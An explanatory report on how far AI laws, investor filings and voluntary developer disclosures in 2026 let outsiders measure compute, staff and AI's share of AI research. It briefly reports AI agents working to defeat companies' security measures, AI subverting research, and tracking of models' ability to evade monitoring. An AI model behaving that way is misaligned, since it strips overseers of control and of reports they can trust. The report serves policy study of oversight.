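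In August, OpenAI said that California should amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The next month, Newsom issued an order on AI safety, *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026). It cited apparent attempts to use AI to make biological weapons and cases of AI agents working to defeat companies' security measures. He had just signed a law to certify independent organisations that review models for safety risks.

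The order also led to recommendations, which the state released on 18 November. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the recommendations include state safety standards, mandatory independent testing during and after training, and the power to order an emergency shutdown. They would also let the state limit recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input, and would require transparency about automated AI research.

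That last requirement could supply what SB 53 lacks, depending on how legislators define it. A description of how a company uses AI would add little to the existing summaries, but a regularly reported figure for the share of R&D compute running AI agents would be a major gain. In *Policy can still work on short timelines*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) thought it very possible that California would pass such measures early in 2027, or a related limit on the percentage of compute that companies use for research and development. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with the legislature on the recommendations from January. To enforce a percentage limit, the state would need to know a company's R&D compute and its total compute.

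### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) does not appear to fill the gaps in California's law. In September 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection compared SB 53 with the version of the RAISE Act then awaiting the New York governor's decision. It listed no additional New York reporting requirements on compute, research staff or AI use in research. New York's bill gave companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $30 million for repeat offences, but it did not require a transparency report for each released model. New York has since enacted its law, and Illinois has passed one too. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a comparison by the American Enterprise Institute, describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

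### A safety law as a source of statistics

SB 53's supporters could fairly object that its lack of economic data is not a failure, because legislators wrote it to prevent disasters. A company's headcount is of little use in judging whether its model could help someone make a weapon. Extra questions would also have given opponents another reason to resist a bill that had already lost its audit requirement. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* argues that the law's value lies in continuous oversight, with annual framework updates, quarterly summaries and incident reports informing one another.

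The legislature wanted SB 53 to produce evidence as well as safe conduct. Its findings, in the copy of the law held by AGORA, call for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" and for legislation to track the frontier of AI research. *Trust but Verify*, a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (Ziosi, 2026), describes SB 53 as a way to produce more evidence about AI's risks to improve later policies. The provisions only partly match these aims. The Assembly committee noted that the bill sets no particular standards for what developers disclose about how they handle risk.

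The Reason Foundation expects the quarterly summaries to become a formality unless the Office analyses them and shares what it learns. Brookings is more hopeful, but the continuous oversight it describes also depends on someone comparing each quarter's summary with the last. This is easier if the summaries contain the same few figures each time.

Safety and statistics have also become harder to separate. According to the Carnegie report, California will need to respond to the possibility of AI fully automating AI research, and the state's November recommendations treat this as a danger in its own right. To judge how close that is, officials would need much the same information as researchers doing an attribution study.

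### Scoring California's law

| What a study needs | What the state receives | What developers must publish |
|---|---|---|
| Final-run compute | No figure | No figure |
| R&D compute, split by use | No figure | No figure |
| Research staff | No figure | No figure |
| Research spending | No figure | No figure |
| AI use in research | Possibly a mention in internal-use summaries | How large developers manage risks from internal use |
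| Dated capability scores | Possibly some test results for unreleased models | Release date, and for large developers a summary of risk test results |

California's law collects less data on compute than either of the other two sets of rules. The US proposal would have produced notices that a run had passed the threshold, and EU developers must record total compute. In California, each company works out for itself whether it has passed 10^26 operations and does not have to show anyone the calculation.

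The law does better on frequency, since four summaries a year from each large developer would be enough to follow changes in internal use. The summaries also cover models that a company never releases. But companies choose what goes into them and may choose different schedules, so the summaries might not be comparable even for someone who could read them all.

Anyone can read the frameworks and transparency reports, analyse them and publish the results, which is more than researchers can do with the EU's compute records. However, these reports give an attribution study at most a release date and some summarised test results. The Office of Emergency Services could study the confidential summaries, but without figures for compute or staff, it could not separate their contributions from AI's.

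## What outsiders could learn about compute before and after the rules

None of the three sets of rules makes developers publish their training compute. The rules could still have encouraged disclosure indirectly, since a company that has to calculate the figure for the AI Office can publish it with little extra work. Checking whether that happened requires a measure of public disclosure that covers the periods before and after the rules. An index that researchers at Stanford and other universities have published three times comes closest.

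### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) measures how much AI companies disclose about their flagship models and how they build and distribute them. Each of its 100 indicators describes what a company must disclose to satisfy it. This first edition came out in October 2023, the month President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, and was meant to encourage disclosure as well as track it.

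| Edition | Companies | Source of the information | Average score | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | 58 | 85 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six | 41 | 95 |

Much of the rise in 2024 came from the change of method. The researchers asked companies to submit reports, and each company's report included previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. Compute was one of the three areas with the most new information, and several companies revealed for the first time how many operations and what hardware they had used to build their flagship models. BIS had sent out its confidential survey a few months earlier, but the public learned more about compute in those months from academics with no legal powers than from the government.

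The gains did not last. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists training compute among the topics on which companies disclose least, along with training data, the use of models after release and the models' economic effects. In 2025, the developer AI21 Labs stopped reporting three figures it had disclosed in 2024: training compute (6 × 10^23 operations), energy use (570,000 to 760,000 kilowatt-hours) and carbon dioxide emissions (2 to 300 tonnes).

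Some of the fall in the average comes from changes to the index. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team made several indicators harder to satisfy and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and Midjourney, which tied for the lowest score at 14. But companies in the 2024 edition also lost points: Mistral lost 37, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, and Google, Anthropic and Amazon between 2 and 6 each.

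The average is also a poor measure of compute disclosure. Only nine of the 100 indicators in the 2025 edition concern compute. They cover hardware, operations, energy, environmental effects and how companies allocate their compute. If every company went from disclosing nothing about compute to disclosing everything, the average would rise by nine points.

### Why the index cannot show what the rules did

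The 2025 edition came too early to judge most of the rules. Wan and colleagues had finalized the scores by October 2025, about two months after the EU duties began and before California's law took effect. The EU duties did not yet apply to models already on the market when they began. No 2026 edition appears to be out as of early December 2026.

Even a well-timed edition would leave the cause of any change uncertain. Disclosure might have fallen further without the rules, or competition between developers might have outweighed any effect of the rules. Wan and colleagues found that companies that had signed the EU's Code of Practice scored slightly higher than the rest. Most of the difference came from items unrelated to compute, such as usage policies, and the signatories may have been more open before they signed.

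A comparison between topics would be more informative. EU law requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but not to publish their training compute. If the next edition found that companies disclosed more about data but not about compute, that would be some evidence that a duty to publish works. If disclosure changed similarly for both, the cause would probably be something else. For many of the most opaque topics, Wan and colleagues do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

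### Epoch AI's database of models

Epoch AI's database could provide a more direct series because it records training compute for each model. A researcher could calculate what share of each year's leading models had a figure from the developer, an outside estimate, or no figure. Epoch AI does not appear to have published these shares, so it is unclear whether the share with developer-reported figures rose or fell after 2023.

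Anyone doing the count would have to decide how precise an estimate must be. For OpenAI's video model Sora Turbo, Epoch AI used a range from 10^24 to 10^26 operations, which is too wide to tell whether the model passed the EU threshold. The range for GPT-4o was narrower, at 1 to 5 × 10^25, but a count with a single "estimated" category would group the two models together.

The share of models with a compute figure could also rise without any company disclosing more. Epoch AI estimated the size of the cluster that trained GPT-4.5 partly from satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. Better images would improve the database, and a before-and-after comparison could wrongly credit the rules with the improvement.

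### How OpenAI divided its compute in 2024

In 2025 Epoch AI combined its estimates of individual models with press reports to work out how OpenAI had spent its compute budget the year before. The finding that final runs made up 9.6% of R&D compute spending comes from this work. With the cost of serving users added, the division looks like this:

| Use | Spending in 2024 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
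| Final training runs of released models | About $0.5 billion | 7% |
| Experiments, unreleased models and other R&D | About $4.5 billion | 66% |
| Serving users | $1.8 billion | 26% |

The totals come from documents that OpenAI gave investors in September 2024 and that journalists saw, so the last quarter's figures are projections. According to the press reports, OpenAI spent $3 billion on training compute and $1.8 billion on running models for users. It also booked $1 billion as one year's share of a research compute cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years, which makes the full cost $2 billion. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how the company separates training from research, so Epoch AI added the two to get $5 billion for R&D.

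If OpenAI had spread the research cost over three years, the R&D total would be $6 billion and the final runs would account for about 8% of it. The cost of the final runs is much less certain. For GPT-4.5, Epoch AI assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The low ends of all three ranges give a cost of $130 million, and the high ends give $1.2 billion. Both extremes are unlikely, but even at $1.2 billion, GPT-4.5's run would be only about a quarter of R&D compute spending.

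The figure for serving users seems to exclude Microsoft's spending on running OpenAI's models in its own products, but this does not affect the R&D figure.

So the evidence is good enough to conclude that final runs use a minority of R&D compute, but not to give an exact percentage. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from $5 billion to about $9 billion in 2025, even though GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.45, growth of that size would speed up research by about 30% if compute prices stayed the same.

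### Anthropic's stock-market filing

A company that wants to sell shares to the public in the United States must first file a registration statement, called an S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). This requirement is meant to protect investors and is unrelated to AI. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) became public on 26 October, and the company had amended it three times by 17 November. The filing gave outsiders their first audited annual accounts for Anthropic, plus unaudited results for the first nine months of 2026.

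Anthropic's accounts include a line for "compute and infrastructure", which was $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It was $2.334 billion a year earlier, so it grew 3.8-fold, close to Epoch AI's outside estimate of about fourfold a year. Dina's *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (2026) reported that compute costs were 58% of revenue in the third quarter. On revenue of $17.0 billion, that is about $9.8 billion, more than in the whole first half.

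Researchers would need two more facts to turn this into R&D compute. One is how much of the money went to research, because the line combines research with serving customers. US accounting rules also require companies to disclose their total research and development expense, but that total combines compute with salaries. Neither figure shows the spending on research compute alone, which an attribution study needs.

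Outsiders also don't know the price Anthropic paid per unit of compute. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that the company's compute costs were 77% higher in the third quarter than in the second. But $5.0 billion of the third-quarter bill was for short-term compute, which Anthropic says costs significantly more than compute bought under multiyear contracts. If short-term compute cost twice as much and Anthropic bought none in the second quarter, the amount of compute grew by only about 32%.

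Accounting changes will make later figures harder to compare with these. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a cloud service and record the cost as the capacity became available. Now it increasingly leases the equipment, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and spreads the cost over time. Its reported expenses could therefore differ between two quarters with the same number of working chips.

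Strauss and O'Reilly point out that Anthropic does not say how much of its contracted capacity has been delivered or is in use, or how many tokens its models process for customers. They want AI companies to report such figures under common definitions, as oil and gas producers must for output, prices and costs. They have investors in mind, but customer token volumes would also help researchers. A researcher who knew roughly how many operations each token takes could estimate the compute that serves customers and subtract it from the total, leaving R&D compute and idle time.

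### Commitments, staff and AI use in the filing

The largest compute figure in the filing concerns future spending. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reported that Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The October version left this total blank, and readers arrived at very different totals. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gave a headline figure far below the roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), published two days later.

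Commitments are a weak guide to how much compute a company will use and when. About $213.8 billion of the total depends on conditions or on contracts that can end early, according to AdValorem's *Anthropic’s Amended S-1* (2026). Anthropic expects to pay $69.8 billion in the 12 months after September 2026, while four quarters of expenses at the third-quarter level would total $39 billion. The difference suggests rapid growth, though payments and expenses do not always fall in the same period. None of these figures separates compute for research from compute for serving customers.

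Anthropic gives a company-wide headcount, which grew from roughly 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Its revenue grew fourteenfold in a year, so it has probably hired many people in sales and support, and the number of researchers may have grown more slowly.

Personnel expenses are even less useful as a measure of research labour. They were $3.152 billion in the first half of 2026, nearly six times the figure for a year earlier. But $1.9 billion of the $2.6 billion increase was stock-based compensation, the value of shares the company gives its employees. This expense depends on the share price as well as the number of staff, so it can grow much faster than the amount of work they do.

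In the amended filing, Anthropic also warned investors in early November that it might "imminently meet" its safety policy's threshold for AI's effect on research, which it defines as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The warning matters because a company can face legal claims for misleading investors. But it is based on internal estimates and expectations about future models, and it contains no number that a researcher could put into the accounting formula.

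### Other developers' accounts

OpenAI does not appear to have made a public filing yet. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote in late October that its listing was now expected in 2027. Until then, researchers have only partial figures for the company's total compute. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. OpenAI has also disclosed its data centres' electric power capacity, which Epoch AI uses to estimate its computing capacity. Neither figure separates research from other uses.

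MiniMax and Z.ai, the two Chinese developers that listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, gave more useful detail than Anthropic's compute line does, because their prospectuses list the cost of R&D compute separately from the cost of running models for customers. The table compares their figures with the best figures for Anthropic and OpenAI. It uses Epoch AI's breakdown of spending for every company except OpenAI.

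| | Source | R&D compute | Serving users | R&D share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | Press reports | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Press reports | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Prospectus | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | Prospectus | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

The press figures for Anthropic are year-end projections that the company called optimistic, and Epoch AI calculated the cost of serving users from a reported profit margin. Anthropic's filing allows one check on the press figures. The reports put 2025 revenue at $4.5 billion, and the audited figure is $4.6 billion. The close match is reassuring about revenue but does not confirm how the reports divided up the compute.

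The shares range from 60% to 95%, so there is no standard ratio to apply to Anthropic's 2026 total. The Hong Kong documents show that a company can publish the split, but MiniMax and Z.ai are small. Each spent less on R&D compute in those periods than Anthropic spent on all compute in a typical week of the third quarter of 2026.

### What an outside researcher could fill in by December 2026

| What a study needs | Best public source | Main weakness |
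|---|---|---|
| Final-run compute | Developers' figures for some open models, Epoch AI's estimates for others | Two methods differ by about 20% for Llama 3.1 405B; the range for GPT-4o is fivefold |
| R&D compute | Press reports for OpenAI (2024) and Anthropic (2025); prospectuses for MiniMax and Z.ai | No split for Anthropic or OpenAI in 2026 |
| Research staff | Anthropic's total headcount | Includes sales, support and other staff |
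| Research spending | Anthropic's compute and personnel expenses | Compute includes serving customers; personnel costs depend on the share price |
| AI use in research | Companies' own statements | No common measure |
| Dated capability scores | Public test results | Late or missing for unreleased models |

None of the information in the first four rows comes from a report made under the AI rules. The best 2026 figures, on Anthropic's spending and headcount, come from disclosures required to inform investors.

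Recent data is most complete for Anthropic, so it is the best developer on which to try the accounting formula from outside. Its compute spending grew 3.8-fold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. If research kept a constant share of that spending and prices did not change, R&D compute also grew 3.8-fold. If the share fell from 60% to 40% as the number of customers rose, it grew only about 2.6-fold. Headcount grew about 2.7-fold a year on average, but the number of researchers might have grown by only half.

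With Greenblatt's exponents, research would go 3.2 times as fast under the higher pair of figures, even without help from AI, and 1.9 times as fast under the lower pair. If Anthropic's actual rate of progress had doubled in that year, AI would have contributed a factor of 1.05 in the lower case. In the higher case, staff and compute would account for more progress than the company made. Other exponents, or a change in the price of compute, would widen the range.

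## Measures proposed in 2026 and the figures developers chose to publish

Investor filings show how fast a developer's spending grows, but not what AI contributes to its research. In 2026, two groups of researchers proposed figures that would help show that contribution, and Anthropic and OpenAI published some figures of their own, though the law didn't require it.

### Four measures that bear on attribution

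In March, Chan and colleagues proposed 14 measures of how much AI research is done by AI, how fast AI progresses, and how well people oversee the research. They think no single measure tracks automation perfectly, so companies should read several together. Four of the 14 are close to what an attribution study needs. The table shows to whom they recommend each of the four.

| Measure | To companies | To outside researchers | For confidential reports to governments |
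|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain in compute efficiency | No | No | No |
| Researcher headcount and performance | Yes | Yes | No |
| Division of compute among research uses | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Compute's share of research spending | Yes | No | Yes |

Chan and colleagues focus their recommendations on measures they consider relatively neglected, so the first row does not mean that they think efficiency is unimportant. They describe the other three as relatively straightforward for companies to track.

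The yearly gain in compute efficiency is the factor by which the training compute needed for a given capability falls in a year. It is part of the outcome that an attribution study tries to explain. If one model reaches a score with 8 × 10^25 operations and another reaches it a year later with 2 × 10^25, efficiency has grown fourfold. The calculation requires each model's training compute and scores on the same test, and outsiders often have neither. The result can also mislead if a company distils the newer model from a larger one and leaves out the larger one's compute.

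Chan and colleagues use researcher headcount as a sign of both automation and the rate of progress. If a research team shrinks while progress does not slow, AI has probably taken over some of the work. But a growing team is no evidence against automation, since a company may want more researchers once they become more productive. Performance data would help because a headcount treats a new graduate and an experienced research lead as equal. Such data can concern individuals, and Chan and colleagues accept that privacy may be a reason to share some measures only with auditors or key officials.

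The division of compute among research uses is the most important of the four measures for attribution. Tadepalli's objection to METR's estimate, for example, depends on how fast Anthropic's R&D compute grew. Chan and colleagues think outsiders can begin to estimate this division from public sources, as Epoch AI did for OpenAI's 2024 spending.

Companies would first have to agree on how to count work that AI starts. Suppose an AI agent uses one unit of compute to plan an experiment, and the experiment uses 50. A company could record one unit of AI labour and 50 of experiments, or 51 units of AI-led research. Researchers who want to separate AI labour from other R&D compute need the first version. Dean and Larsen propose that each entry in a company's log identify the agent that started the job and any further jobs it launched, which would let the company report compute both ways.

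Compute's share of research spending is the fraction of the research budget spent on computing instead of people. A company pays for AI labour through its compute budget and for human labour through salaries, so the share should rise as AI takes over human work. It may also rise because chips have become more expensive.

Compute's share of spending can depend heavily on how stock-based compensation is treated. Anthropic's stock-market filing puts company-wide compute at about 81% of combined compute and personnel expenses in the first half of 2025 and 74% a year later, but the 2026 share would have been 88% without a $1.9 billion increase in stock-based compensation. These figures include compute used to serve customers and pay for staff outside research, but a share calculated for research alone would have the same weakness.

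Chan and colleagues recommend that governments set up systems for confidential reporting, possibly as industry-wide aggregates. Besides the two measures in the table, they suggest tracking both the use of AI in high-stakes decisions and incidents in which AI subverts the research process. A government that collected only these four measures would know how developers divided their compute, but not how many researchers they had or how fast their methods improved.

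### What to disclose about internal models

In April, Charnock and colleagues proposed measures covering the models that developers use for "privileged tasks", which include AI research, engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research and maintaining core infrastructure. The monthly share of internal AI use that runs on these models would help an attribution study most, but its definition is unclear.

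Two companies could reach very different figures for the share of internal use that runs on internally deployed models. Charnock and colleagues define these models by the privileged tasks they do, and deliberately include models that the developer also sells. But when they explain the measure, they contrast internally deployed models with public ones. If 30% of a company's internal use runs on an unreleased research model and 70% on a public model that staff use for both research and office work, the share is 100% under the definition, because both models do privileged tasks. It is only 30% if the company leaves out public models.

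Several other items on their list would help with an attribution study:

- scores for internal models on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, which test AI research and software engineering
- whether an internal model is a fine-tuned or distilled version of a public one
- roughly how many employees have access to it

The scores would help most, because they would show when models that the public cannot use reached a given level of capability. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting them at each major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes sooner. But the tests are hard to run reliably, and the best models may be so close to the maximum that further progress would barely raise their scores.

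Charnock and colleagues accept that these disclosures have drawbacks. Details of compute allocation could reveal a company's strategy, or show competitors, long before release, that it had begun a large training run. If a company publicly reported a large shift towards internal use, its rivals might feel they had to speed up their own research.

They propose that developers publish high-level summaries and give the details to regulators or trusted third parties. A developer could, for example, publish a ratio and keep the chip-hours behind it confidential. It could tell auditors immediately which family a model belongs to and tell the public after a short delay. They think this is feasible partly because Anthropic had already published a figure of this kind. Its staff reported that Mythos Preview made them four times as productive on average.

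That example also shows how much a summary can lose, because "four times as productive" has several meanings, as Greenblatt pointed out. A high-level figure is useful for attribution only if the company also publishes the question it answers.

### Anthropic's measure of AI-led research

On 17 September 2026, Anthropic proposed three measures and published its own results for each. The measures cover how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. A forum post by Park (2026), *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, describes them as a proposal that other developers could adopt.

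To measure AI-led research, Anthropic used a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3, people and AI collaborate, while at AL4, AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction under a person's supervision.

| Level | Share of Anthropic's AI R&D work, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| AL5, fully autonomous | 0% |
| AL4, AI-led | 26% |
| AL3, collaborative | More than 64% |
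| AL0 to AL2, assisted or no AI | Less than 10% |

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 model-development tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July. It sorted them into a hierarchy of 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out the tasks and how much they used AI, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels of AI use.

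By the same measure, Claude led less than 1% of the work in February. Errors in the method would have to be very large to produce a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months. But Claude graded its own role, and Park notes that outside verification would need a third party or another company's model to check the grading. The sample may also favour AI-led work, because agents leave more extensive logs than people often do.

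The index measures AI's role in tasks, not the time it saves, so the same index value is consistent with different research speeds. Suppose the shares in the table match the shares of staff time the tasks would take without AI. If AI-led tasks now take no human time and AI saves no time on other tasks, researchers are 1.35 times as productive. If AI also halves the time collaborative tasks take, they are about 2.4 times as productive. With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55 for labour, research would go about 1.2 times as fast in the first case and 1.6 times as fast in the second.

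The index could rise without AI replacing any human work. A company with 100 human-led tasks might give AI another 35 small tasks that nobody would otherwise have done. AI would then lead 26% of the company's tasks.

A single company's figures can differ widely depending on the measure. According to Park, Anthropic had earlier reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code it merged. The 26% figure is probably a better guide to AI's role in research, since much of research is deciding which code to write and interpreting the results.

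Anthropic's figures on oversight incidentally give some indication of the volume of AI labour. Park reports that about 30,000 agents were active at the same time on the company's most-used internal platform. IT之家 adds that Anthropic analysed over a billion agent decisions from August. Regular counts of either would show how fast agent use was growing, but not how much each agent achieved.

### One week of compute allocation

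Anthropic also had a reason, not addressed in its filing, to publish compute figures. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) reports that the company called compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". An outside auditor can check how many chips a company ran more easily than how much its researchers achieved.

The results cover 13 to 20 July 2026. Safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's AI R&D compute. There was also a figure of 12%, but published accounts disagree about what it means:

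- Park describes it as safety's share within AI-led research.
- EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) describes it as AI-driven research's share of all AI R&D compute.

Park's account is much more detailed, which is some reason to prefer it. EconoTimes' version would be close to the split an attribution study needs, though researchers would still have to know whether the 12% covered only the compute that ran the agents or also the experiments they launched. Under Park's reading, the figure shows only how safety work differs between AI-led research and research as a whole.

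Anthropic does not appear to have published the total R&D compute needed to convert the two percentages into amounts. It also does not appear to have published the split between experiments and final runs, or the number of researchers.

A large training run can also distort a figure that covers only one week. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of R&D compute in an ordinary week, six of them for safety. If a final training run adds 50 units the next week, safety's share falls to 4% even though safety researchers still use six units. The monthly average that Charnock and colleagues suggest would reduce this problem, but a run lasting several months could still distort the average. IT之家 reports that Anthropic warned against treating the safety share as a measure of overall effort, because safety research usually needs less compute than frontier training.

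Dean and Larsen propose a fuller disclosure. Companies would regularly publish their compute allocation, perhaps every two weeks, with an explanation of the method and an estimate of the error rate. They would also publish the ratios they used to convert different chips into a common unit. Without those ratios, a company could appear to change its allocation just by moving research from old chips to new ones.

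### The loss curves

In November and December, OpenAI and Anthropic published a different kind of figure, their models' pretraining loss. It measures how poorly a model predicts text after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, so a lower number is better.

OpenAI's chief scientist published the first curve on 22 November. Pachocki (2026) argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers should use perplexity, another way of expressing loss, as a shared measure of progress. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options that would leave a model as uncertain as it is about the next token. If loss is calculated with natural logarithms, as is usual, losses of 0.90 and 0.69 correspond to perplexities of about 2.5 and 2.

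Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities once loss reaches about 0.68 to 0.70. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based on loss and other measurements, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), publishing Anthropic's own loss curve and saying that labs rarely share such data. The curve goes back to the first Claude model in 2023, according to the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (*Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型*, 2026). It also includes unreleased internal models from August, September and November 2026. The November model had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model, on a general measure of capability.

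These curves are outcome data, because they show what a developer got from its compute, staff and methods at known dates. They also avoid two of the delays that affect public test scores, since a company can measure loss before it finishes training a model and can include models it never releases. None of the three sets of reporting rules requires developers to report loss. The EU's documentation form comes closest, since it requires the number of operations and tokens used in training, but these are inputs.

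Loss would be most useful alongside the training compute for each model. Suppose a developer trains two models a year apart with 5 × 10^25 operations each, and the second has a lower loss. If the old methods would have needed 2 × 10^26 operations to reach that loss, efficiency has grown fourfold. Chan and colleagues want to track this yearly gain. Without the compute figures, readers could not tell whether a fall in loss came from better methods, a larger run or both.

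On the day Kaplan's article appeared, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on X that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心 reports that he included models that had advanced the frontier, and that many were far below that figure. The figure is an upper limit for an unspecified majority of models, so researchers cannot use it to measure how training compute grew from one model to the next.

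The rules have a weakness. If California's rule for counting compute gives totals similar to McCandlish's, most of Anthropic's 2026 releases were not frontier models under the state's law, so it did not require transparency reports for them. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had started training even one model above the state's threshold. Many of the same releases could exceed the lower EU threshold.

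McCandlish's limit also fits the evidence that final runs use a small part of R&D compute. On H100 chips, at the 41% utilisation that Meta reported and $2 per chip-hour, a run at the limit of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million. Epoch AI's Josh You puts Anthropic's third-quarter computing bill at almost $10 billion in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, so the run would be about 1.4% of that bill.

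### Why loss is an incomplete outcome

*Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese news summary, presents Kaplan's three objections to basing a limit on loss, with figures. The most important for attribution is that loss does not capture what models gain from reinforcement learning, a problem seen in several models. The index in the table, AECI, is a composite measure of capability.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
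|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Sonnets | 140 |
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A study that used only loss would find almost no progress from GPT-4o to o3, though the index rose by 22 points. It would also rank GPT-4.5 above o3.

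OpenAI's curve has the same gap on a larger scale. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) found little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. The loss began to improve again with GPT-5.3. Mowshowitz concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came from later training and reasoning models.

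Kaplan chose examples that support his argument, but independent evidence exists for models whose weights anyone can download. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimates that capability among reasoning models with the same loss rose 52% as fast as the overall frontier for reasoning models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35 to 75%. A loss curve would therefore not show about half of the progress. Ivanov is unsure whether the result applies to closed models such as Claude and GPT.

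The second objection is that a company can change its loss by adjusting how it trains a model or formats the test. Even companies that try to be accurate get different numbers. According to oaoage, each company measures loss with its own code, so only the slopes are comparable.

Differences in how companies divide text into tokens also make their reported losses hard to compare. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. Suppose two models predict the same passage equally well, with a total loss of 900. A company that divides the passage into 1,000 tokens would report a loss of 0.90 per token, while one that divides it into 1,300 would report 0.69, which is inside the range where Pachocki expects transformative capabilities. Dividing the total loss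 by the number of characters instead would remove this difference if both companies used the same text.

The slopes have problems too. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that OpenAI's curve may not correct for this. The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the way the curve was measured produced its shape. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that it tested the models on only a small amount of text.

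Kaplan's third objection, on policy, is that a limit on loss would push developers towards reinforcement learning, which could be more dangerous. The limit would also make loss less useful for research, because loss would leave out more of the progress. Kaplan prefers to combine several measures, and Anthropic plans to track overall capability, models' ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

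### How much weight voluntary figures can bear

Researchers can learn more about AI's role and the pace of unreleased models from the voluntary figures of late 2026 than from any report that developers have had to publish. The figures also came out quickly, with Anthropic describing its agents' August work by mid-September and its November model by early December.

Each release was also part of an argument. Anthropic published its September measures days after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on developers to coordinate a slowdown. Pachocki wanted limits based on loss, and Kaplan wanted to show why loss was not enough. The companies chose what to measure with those arguments in mind. That doesn't make the figures wrong, but the companies may hold others that would support different conclusions.

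Competitive pressure can encourage disclosure as well as secrecy. Pachocki wrote that publishing the curve would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighed this. After OpenAI published, Mowshowitz and others urged competitors to do the same, and Anthropic did so within two weeks. A month earlier, Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in its study of the company's internal data. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspected that the redacted material included equivalent loss figures, though Calvin had no inside information. If so, Anthropic soon published the kind of information it had treated as too sensitive to release.

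Voluntary figures could carry more legal weight without a new reporting law. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies include their compute allocation in the safety frameworks that California requires, as a first step towards financial disclosures or rules with stronger penalties. They also want third-party auditors to check the numbers. Anthropic has said it plans to embed evaluators from several organisations, who would monitor measures such as those it published in September.

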